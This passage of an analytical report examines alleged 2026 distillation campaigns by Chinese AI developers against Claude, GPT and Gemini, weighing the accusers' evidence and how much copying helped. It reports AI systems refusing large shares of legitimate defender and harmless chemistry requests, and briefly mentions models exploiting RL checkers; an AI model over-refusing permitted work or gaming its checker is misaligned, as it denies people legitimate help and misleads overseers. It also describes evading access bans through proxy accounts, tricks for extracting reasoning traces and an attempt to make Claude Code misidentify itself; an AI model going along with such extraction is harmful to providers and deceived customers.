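The researchers repeated the experiment on an Anthropic demonstration system with classifiers strict enough to refuse 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions. The system even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The skills still transferred when the researchers trained a student on 4,035 of the system's answers about everyday subjects that involve some chemistry. That student recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on ordinary chemistry answers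 from an unguarded Claude model. To block this route too, a provider would have to refuse questions about how people make soap or cheese.

Security workers already face milder versions of this. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 legitimate requests to language models from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those for help with hardening a system (closing its weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of those to analyse malware. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that involves few words associated with attacks. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students explained that they were defending.

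The same overlap makes it hard to delete dangerous knowledge from the teacher. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the vocabulary and reasoning that hazardous and harmless tasks share, so training a model to forget the hazardous tasks tends to make it worse at the harmless ones.

Providers can instead check who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gives trusted defenders more access while keeping basic safeguards for everyone, and Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest similar vetting for advanced science. Vetting suits security teams that want help with exploits, because there are few such teams and they have good reason to identify themselves. It would be much harder to vet everyone who asks an ordinary question, such as one about cheese.

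## What campaigns have companies and governments reported?

American companies and agencies publicly described about a dozen distillation campaigns in 2026, including Zhipu's attempt to learn hacking from Claude Fable. Almost all the accused are Chinese developers. The companies that say their models were copied supplied nearly all the figures.

### Three accusations in February

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. Just Security reports that OpenAI described DeepSeek employees writing code to gain access to those models. According to The Decoder, the memo also covered China's construction of power plants and the growth of ChatGPT, so OpenAI was probably arguing for policy as well as reporting an incident.

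Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. Accounts differ on whom Google blamed. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all blamed Chinese companies that month, but The Decoder mentions only companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

On 23 February, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but targeted reasoning most directly. Some of its requests asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces an explanation written afterwards, not the hidden trace itself. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted agentic skills, meaning the ability to work through long tasks with tools such as a code editor. MiniMax's campaign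 was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

All three companies got around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services run large networks of accounts, mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replace any account that the provider bans. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says that such services often open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use credentials stolen from legitimate companies.

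### The White House joins in

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science office, made the accusation official in a memo. In it, he blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China" and described tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as quoted by Lawfare. Kratsios also warned that distillation can remove guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The companies are worried about losing different safeguards, those against weapons and hacking. Beijing replied by stressing China's technological self-reliance, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

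In late June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of the largest distillation attack then known. According to Uren, it ran from 22 April to 5 June.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within about a week, the White House science office had accused it of using data from Claude to improve the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that the US had shown no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Moonshot's denial, as the press reported it, is fairly narrow, because Claude's answers could have contributed something to a model that Moonshot built mainly by other means.

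On 23 July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Four days later China's government accused American companies of training their own models on Chinese data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Officials from the two countries were more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu that month, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting in cases of intellectual property theft. This account comes from a US official who spoke to Reuters, whose investigation The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

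### The advisory of 8 September

The broadest accusation came from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies said that since at least late 2024, these six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges. They also claimed that distillation is the core of how the six build their models, which is a separate question from whether distillation took place.

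The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly used and the abilities it wanted. They said Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and StepFun had used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Besides proxy services, according to the agencies, the companies had accessed models through cloud providers and through aggregators, which offer many developers' models in one place and hide information about who is using them. To save money, teams of developers had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

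Some of these details are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and say it helped to train R1 and V3. But the list of teachers includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and a longer period. Moonshot's list includes one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose permissive licence probably allows distillation.

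This suggests that nobody checked the lists very carefully. It doesn't refute the main accusation, but any single entry deserves less trust than the accusation itself. The entry about Fable and Kimi K3 matters most politically, and Anthropic didn't mention Fable in its own account of Moonshot, published two days later.

Two Chinese ministries replied on 9 September. The Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

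As Stan points out, the foreign ministry didn't address any of the allegations about particular companies, or the description of how those companies routed their requests. But a ministry may not know what a company's researchers did with their accounts. The companies would know, and Stan was not aware of a detailed rebuttal from any of them.

The agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than directing them. Awareness is easy to believe, at least for the period after the Chengdu meetings, where US officials told Chinese regulators about their concerns. Reuters also found that Chinese policy encourages distillation. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use. But the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction for companies to distil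 American models.

### Anthropic's second report

On 10 September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation and gave exchange counts for five of them. The counts add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total, and Alibaba accounts for almost 80%. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

Alibaba's campaign made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply, and Anthropic says the results helped train three generations of Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about one exchange per account every 100 seconds. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research on model architecture and RL, which breaks Anthropic's rules but isn't distillation.

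Zhipu used far fewer accounts, rotating through 273 over ten days in June. It recorded Claude's reasoning traces, then sent them back to Claude to clean up for training. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in that period and says most were for cleaning. One trace may have passed through Claude several times, so a large number of exchanges doesn't necessarily mean a large amount of new training material.

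Another company, which Anthropic doesn't name in this context, ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. The great majority failed. The company then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

A company can also get Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from apps or routing services that had logged their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. Banning accounts does little against a buyer like this, because the conversations took place before the buyer was involved.

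Anthropic accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. That may be right, but reselling American models in a country where their makers don't offer them could also be profitable in itself.

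Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. This would be expected if distillers depend on resold access, but Anthropic may also have failed to detect any attempts.

### Whose conversations were copied?

Many of the people whose messages were part of these campaigns did not know that Claude was involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude instead of running Kimi, and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

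DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers who used its models through outside coding tools. Anthropic thinks that Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops the MiMo models, answered its customers with its own models but saved their conversations and later replayed them to Claude. Most of the replaying began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to collect the conversations. But companies often offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi might have thought of using the conversations only later.

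Customers' conversations are valuable to a distiller because they contain real tasks with the context of someone's work, and millions of such tasks would be hard to invent.

The first harm to customers is that they lose control of their data. Someone who chooses Kimi has agreed, at most, to let Moonshot handle what they type. In a relay, the message also passes through a proxy service, which may log and sell it, before reaching an American company. The customer can't object or ask anyone to delete it, because they don't know where it went. If the conversation enters a training set, a later model might reproduce parts of it.

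Anthropic's examples show how sensitive some of the material was:

- An engineer building a system for a major Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working credentials from several large companies.
- An IT operator exposed credentials for a database belonging to a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence.
- A user whom Anthropic believes was likely affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance data on one person, collected from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

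Leaked credentials are dangerous as long as they work, and owners who haven't heard about the leak have no reason to change them. In the last example, the person under surveillance had even less say than the user.

In Xiaomi's case, the material included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Much of it came through routing services popular in the US and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign that it contained Americans' data.

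Anthropic calls these practices "likely inconsistent" with privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service, though it says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic itself examined these conversations closely enough to describe individual users, and it published the descriptions. An investigation probably couldn't avoid reading some of the conversations, but the customers hadn't agreed to this disclosure either.

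If Anthropic is right, customers were also deceived, because they were getting Claude's answers when they thought they were getting Kimi's. Anyone comparing the two models may have been comparing Claude with itself. Moonshot's July denial came before this accusation and concerned only how it had made K3.

### OpenAI's account of July

OpenAI described its case on 30 September, two months after the campaign ended. The 16,000 requests it counted on 24 and 25 July averaged only about four per user. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that further investigation found related requests from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted this activity by 28 July.

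OpenAI's numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's, but they cover only requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. Anthropic's totals also include requests for grading and cleaning, and probably relayed requests.

OpenAI was also more cautious about whom it blamed. It said it couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged together, and it didn't give the size of the core cluster it linked to Moonshot. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Some of the earliest traffic could have been harmless testing by the independent researchers who reported related weaknesses to OpenAI. They ran their tests in early July, when the activity OpenAI noticed was still low, but those tests can hardly explain the surge later that month.

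Infobae's headline says Moonshot launched more than 10,000 attacks, although the article explains that OpenAI attributed only part of the activity to the company. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* also reports that the attribution was partial, but raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. Most of the requests are unlikely to have contributed, because K3 came out more than a week before the peak. Requests from early July, or earlier ones that OpenAI never noticed, could still have done so. According to Tom's Hardware, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge when K3 was new whether Moonshot had used his company's models in this way. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on the September accusation but printed no reply.

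### The figures together

The table lists the accusations that came with a count. A dash means that the accounts cited above give no figure or detail.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Companies and researchers | – | Over 100,000 | – | – |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |
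| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agentic coding, tool use |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Since at least late 2024 | "Millions" | – | Reasoning, coding, agentic skills and others |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
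| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day relay | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days | Reasoning, grading, hacking |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding, grading |
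| OpenAI, September | Core cluster linked to Moonshot, others unknown | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 on the two peak days | Over 4,000 on those days, over 15,000 in all | Hidden reasoning |

The periods differ so much that the totals are misleading on their own. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges averaged about 860,000 a day, while Moonshot's 23 million averaged only about 250,000 a day if they were spread over the full three months. On that assumption, DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large. Alibaba still ranks first, averaging about 1.6 million a day.

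The rows also overlap, so adding up the column would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba covered some of the same weeks as its September figure, and the agencies' "millions" presumably include some exchanges that Anthropic counted in February.

### How do the accusers know?

Anthropic has explained the most about how it linked accounts to companies. In February it said that it had used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in step with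 one another, which suggests that one group controlled them but doesn't identify the group. Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three cases.

A match with a named employee is the strongest of these clues. A proxy service has no obvious reason to attach a DeepSeek researcher's details to someone else's traffic, and millions of exchanges would be a lot for an employee's private project. The timing evidence is weaker because several companies may want the newest Claude model in the same week.

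IP addresses are also of limited use for identifying companies, since rivals share the same proxy services. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To calculate separate totals, it must have divided those accounts' traffic between the companies, but it doesn't explain how. In its September report, Anthropic again claims high confidence and describes what each company did in much more detail, but says less about how it identified them.

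The three agencies state as fact that the campaigns happened, but say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about them. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list models and abilities but don't give the evidence that connects the companies to the requests. The NSA may well have intelligence that it can't publish. The agencies may also have relied partly on companies such as Anthropic, which said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. So the advisory's agreement with Anthropic about MiniMax or Alibaba isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

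Some evidence is independent of the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found researchers who openly described training on the outputs of American models. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training data for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

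The paper names its authors, so readers don't have to infer who did the work. The paper makes it hard to argue that Alibaba would never train on a competitor's outputs. But publishing a method under one's own name is very different from running thousands of false accounts. The evidence for those accounts and for the 151 million exchanges is in Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't inspect.

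## How much do rival models owe to distillation?

Anthropic's logs, even if accurate, can't show how much Claude's answers improved Qwen or Kimi, if at all, because they only record requests. People who conclude that Chinese models are good because they learned from American ones are also assuming that the developers trained on the answers and that their models would have been clearly worse without them. A company could send millions of requests but train on few of the answers, and even training on all of them might improve its model only a little.

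### Requests, training and ability

There is good evidence that the requests happened. The providers have records of them, and Anthropic traced some to named employees. But the numbers come from the providers themselves, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank that works on technological competition with China, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified.

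The evidence about training is patchier. OpenAI called the July activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation. It could conclude little more than that, because it could see what people asked its models for but not what they did with the answers. The best direct evidence comes from papers in which Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, describe training on GPT outputs.

Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which is another clue that they were trained on its outputs. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that a model trained to predict text picks up phrases that recur in it. Lambert is the best-known sceptic in this debate, but he thinks the developers got Claude's reasoning out of the API and fine-tuned on it. He doubts only how much this training achieved. The clue isn't conclusive, because the web now contains a lot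 of chatbot text and a model could pick up the same phrases there.

The newest allegation has even less public evidence to support it. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays reports that both companies trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

There is hardly any evidence of how much distillation adds to a rival model's abilities. As with refusals, only the accused companies could train their own models with and without the closed model's answers and compare the results. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but grants that outsiders can't easily measure what a campaign adds. The gain probably depends on which skill the company wants to copy, the student model's architecture, and how well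 the company can fit the new data into its own training.

### What an exchange count includes

Many of the exchanges Anthropic counted probably never became training examples. Some were used for grading or for cleaning existing traces, and some of Moonshot's were probably customer requests it relayed.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code to write and analyse code for its own software. This presumably made MiniMax's engineers faster, but it doesn't train a model on Claude's text. A coding agent sends a new request at nearly every step, so one task can account for dozens of exchanges.

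In his February essay for Interconnects, Lambert describes most distillation as fairly dull data processing, in which a model uses many tokens to refine existing material into a few good training tokens. So the final training set may be far smaller than the traffic suggests.

The totals can also be too low, because a provider counts only the accounts it has caught and linked to a company. A distiller may be using several providers' models or buying transcripts from data vendors.

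### From exchanges to tokens

The number of tokens that reach the student is roughly

$$T = N \times t \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of exchanges, $t$ the average number of tokens in each, and $f$ the share that the developer keeps for training. The table assumes 5,000 tokens per exchange, close to the average in the set that DeepSeek used to distil R1, and that the developer keeps everything. It compares Anthropic's counts with training sets of known size, some of which come from RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, a guide to post-training.

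| Collection | Exchanges or examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca, early chat training set (2023) | 52,000 | 0.01 billion |
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning set (2024) | about 1 million | 0.5 billion |
| **DeepSeek's campaign, February count** | 150,000 | 0.75 billion |
| R1's distillation set (2025) | 804,745 | 4.3 billion |
| OpenThoughts 3, reasoning set (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| **Moonshot's campaign, February count** | 3.4 million | 17 billion |
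| Olmo 3, SFT set | – | 20 billion |
| **MiniMax's campaign, February count** | 13 million | 65 billion |
| **Alibaba's campaign, September count** | 151 million | 755 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | – | 14,800 billion |

The figure of 5,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption. Lambert used 10,000 to 25,000 and got a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, compared with 82 billion at 5,000. The three agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests a figure closer to 1,000. Even at 1,000, Alibaba's campaign would come to 151 billion tokens, more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's SFT set. At 5,000, less than 3% of Alibaba's material would be enough to match that set.

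So the larger campaigns could have supplied all the fine-tuning data a good model needs, but they couldn't have replaced pretraining. Even the 755 billion tokens are only about 5% of what DeepSeek-V3's base model was trained on, so a distiller still has to build or download a capable base model first.

Lambert calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and suspects that a small team ran them without most of the company knowing. He is probably right about the effect, because DeepSeek already had R1, which could reason at length. But the number of exchanges alone doesn't prove it, since training on only 1,000 traces greatly improved s1, which started from a model that hadn't yet learned to reason at length.

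### The case that distillation is central

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how the six Chinese companies develop models, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company would organise its campaign carefully whether it expected to gain half of its model's ability that way or a twentieth, so the effort is better evidence of what the company hoped to gain than of what it actually gained.

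They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so $5.6 million comes to $2 per chip-hour and includes nothing for data, salaries or failed experiments. But the distilled data needn't have cost much. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $400,000. The bigger saving is the research and expert labour needed to build a model that can write those answers.

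A better argument for the strong view starts from computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the US about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. The Brookings Institution, which Just Security also cites, thinks large-scale distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small.

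Rival models may also keep up for reasons other than distillation. According to Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts*, laboratories with little computing power probably don't find new methods faster than rivals with more, but they can replicate methods that others have found. Replication doesn't require any of the rival's outputs. The computing gap may also be smaller than it appears. Just Security reports that US officials believe DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

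Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want the US government to punish the distillers, but concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed" and say that Chinese companies also make genuine advances of their own. They worry that distillation makes China look stronger than it is, and compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles and planned their defence badly as a result. They also argue that the benefit compounds, because a distilled coding model speeds up work on the next model. That seems plausible, but it makes distillation's contribution even harder to measure, since the later gains would come from the company's own research.

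SCSP is similarly cautious. It acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real progress and warns that benchmark scores can't separate that progress from the effects of distillation. The word "core" is therefore much stronger than what these other supporters of a tough response claim.

### The advisory's dates

Of the twelve American models on the agencies' list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period that the agencies give for DeepSeek's campaign, and most of the others came out too late to have been used for the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, and so was GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". The Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list all came later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025.

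DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025. These could explain Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, but not Sonnet 4.5 unless the campaign ran well past mid-2025.

The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the obvious teacher for a company that wanted reasoning traces in late 2024. As Lambert recalls, OpenAI originally complained that DeepSeek had extracted those traces. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't have hidden reasoning to extract. DeepSeek might still have used them for other things, and the agencies mention legal tasks, question answering and creative writing. But the list gives little support to the claim that the January 2025 version of R1 learned to reason from OpenAI.

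The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks that Fable 5 "likely had no impact". Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in early June. That is enough time to collect answers and do some fine-tuning, but Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process that also includes filtering, more data and extensive RL. Both statements could be nearly right if Moonshot added many of Fable 5's answers late in training and gained little from them.

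### Why the sceptics point to reinforcement learning

According to Lambert, distillation matters mainly in SFT, where the student starts by training on roughly a million prompts with good answers. He expects it to help most when a company moves into a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. In RL, the student has to learn from its own attempts, which Claude's text can't replace, and generating them takes most of the computing power. As developers have scaled up RL, it has contributed more to a model's final performance, so Lambert thinks distillation's share is shrinking.

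He also doubts that anyone uses Fable as a grader throughout RL, because it would be too expensive and the grades would be messy. Anthropic's accusations against Zhipu and Xiaomi suggest that some companies find a closed model's grades worth having, though the reports don't show how much the grades helped.

Access to the newest Claude may also help less than expected. Lambert says that the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. If finding good prompts is harder than getting answers, as it often is, the customers' conversations that Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly collected may have been worth more to them than Claude's replies.

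Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes a stronger version of the argument. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models. RL needs some early successes to build on, and he agrees that distilled traces supply these efficiently. But a developer without them can sample many attempts from its own model, keep the best ones and fine-tune on those, though this takes more compute. In his experience, a closed model's reasoning traces don't solve the harder problems, which are building varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from exploiting the checker.

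Beren also points out that American companies buy worked solutions from human experts through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but copying from a model is much cheaper. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies with their own data.

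These arguments are convincing that the companies could do without distillation, but they don't show that the companies gained little from it. A company may have saved a year of work by distilling even if it could eventually have reached the same point alone. The sceptics' case is strongest for maths and code, where software can check the answers. Lambert himself wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 handled long tasks with tools better than any other model and was therefore worth learning from, although he expected the advantage to fade within months.

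### DeepSeek's denial

DeepSeek has given the most detailed answer of any accused company. It told the referees of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek's own results make this easier to believe. It trained another model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the V3 base model, without any fine-tuning on example traces. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME 2024 maths problems, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1, and it beat R1 on the science test GPQA Diamond, with 75.8% to 71.5%. An early version of R1, which DeepSeek had only fine-tuned on a small set of example traces, solved 59.0% of the maths problems. RL on reasoning tasks then raised the score to 74.0%. R1's main advantages over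 R1-Zero were in programming contests, following instructions and chat. If DeepSeek did use a rival's answers, they could have helped most in those areas.

R1-Zero still depended on a good base model. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that RL can promote a correct answer to first place if it is already among the model's top 15 or so guesses. V3's base model may have guessed well partly because its training data included answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek admits that it found many such answers on the web pages it collected but says it didn't add any on purpose. If so, V3 benefited from OpenAI's models without an attack, as any company training on recent web pages likely does.

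The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, and the statement about pretraining, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, covers only the base model. Even if both are true, DeepSeek could have used closed models' answers to fine-tune V3 after pretraining, or used another company's model. Both statements were made long before the July 2026 campaign that Anthropic describes.

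Nobody outside DeepSeek can check, because the company hasn't published its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique of the *Nature* study, lists "opaque training data disclosure" among its faults. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works without OpenAI's examples. Even if it does, DeepSeek could still have used those examples.

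### Can a student pass its teacher?

People sometimes treat a model that beats its supposed teacher as proof that it can't have been distilled. This doesn't follow. Suppose that a teacher answers 60% of questions correctly on each try, and that a distiller asks every question four times and keeps only the answers that check out. If the tries are independent, the share of questions with at least one correct answer is

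$$1-(1-0.6)^4\approx 97\%$$

The student then learns from a set of answers that is much better than the teacher's usual performance. RL can take it further still.

A student can also learn from several teachers. The agencies say the Chinese companies try to take the best abilities of each American model. If one teacher scores 90 in coding and 70 in maths, and another scores 70 in coding and 90 in maths, a student that scores 85 in both has a higher average than either teacher. It still scores lower than each teacher in that teacher's best subject.

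Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to internal distillation from Opus. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the leading American models this way, but he doesn't rule it out.

### What the lag can show

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so open-weight models now trail closed ones by about as much as Chinese models trail American ones. SCSP tracks the Chinese lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP's values are approximate because it reads them off a chart.

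| Date | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 (release of R1) | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 (163) and Kimi K3 (158) | 5 points |

The American frontier rose from about 142 points in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 about 17 months later, roughly 1.2 points a month. At that rate, American models passed K3's score about four months before Fable 5 came out. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, so its lag was probably about five months. The nine-point gap of November 2025 would be a lag of about seven months.

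A lag of a few months doesn't show whether Chinese companies depend heavily on American outputs. We'd expect a lag if they did, because a distiller can't copy a model before it exists, but we'd expect much the same lag if they were replicating published methods or had fewer chips. Lambert adds that Chinese companies approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look somewhat closer to American companies than they are.

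The gap was smallest when R1 came out, before most of the teacher models on the agencies' list existed. It then grew during the year when, according to the agencies, much of the copying happened. This seems to count against the strong view but doesn't refute it, because the gap might have grown even more without distillation.

Nobody knows how far behind rival models would have been without distillation, which is the number that matters. If American companies blocked most distillation and the gap then grew, that would be decent evidence that distillation had mattered. But the result would be hard to interpret if distillers moved from Claude to GPT-6 Astra, as the October reports allege.

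### Interests and secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their best models, while many of the Chinese models they complain about are free to download. The Straits Times points out that this threatens companies that have invested billions in infrastructure. The American companies therefore benefit if customers and lawmakers believe that a cheap rival owes its quality to copying. That incentive doesn't make their logs false, but they chose which figures to publish and how to describe them.

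The sceptics have interests too. Lambert builds open models, some of them trained on the outputs of closed ones, and he worries that a panic could lead to restrictions on the Chinese models that American researchers use. Beren's employer would be worse off if distillation became disreputable.

The accused companies could answer some of these questions but mostly haven't. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, none of the six responded to requests for comment, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. American companies don't publish their training data either, so secrecy isn't in itself a sign of guilt.

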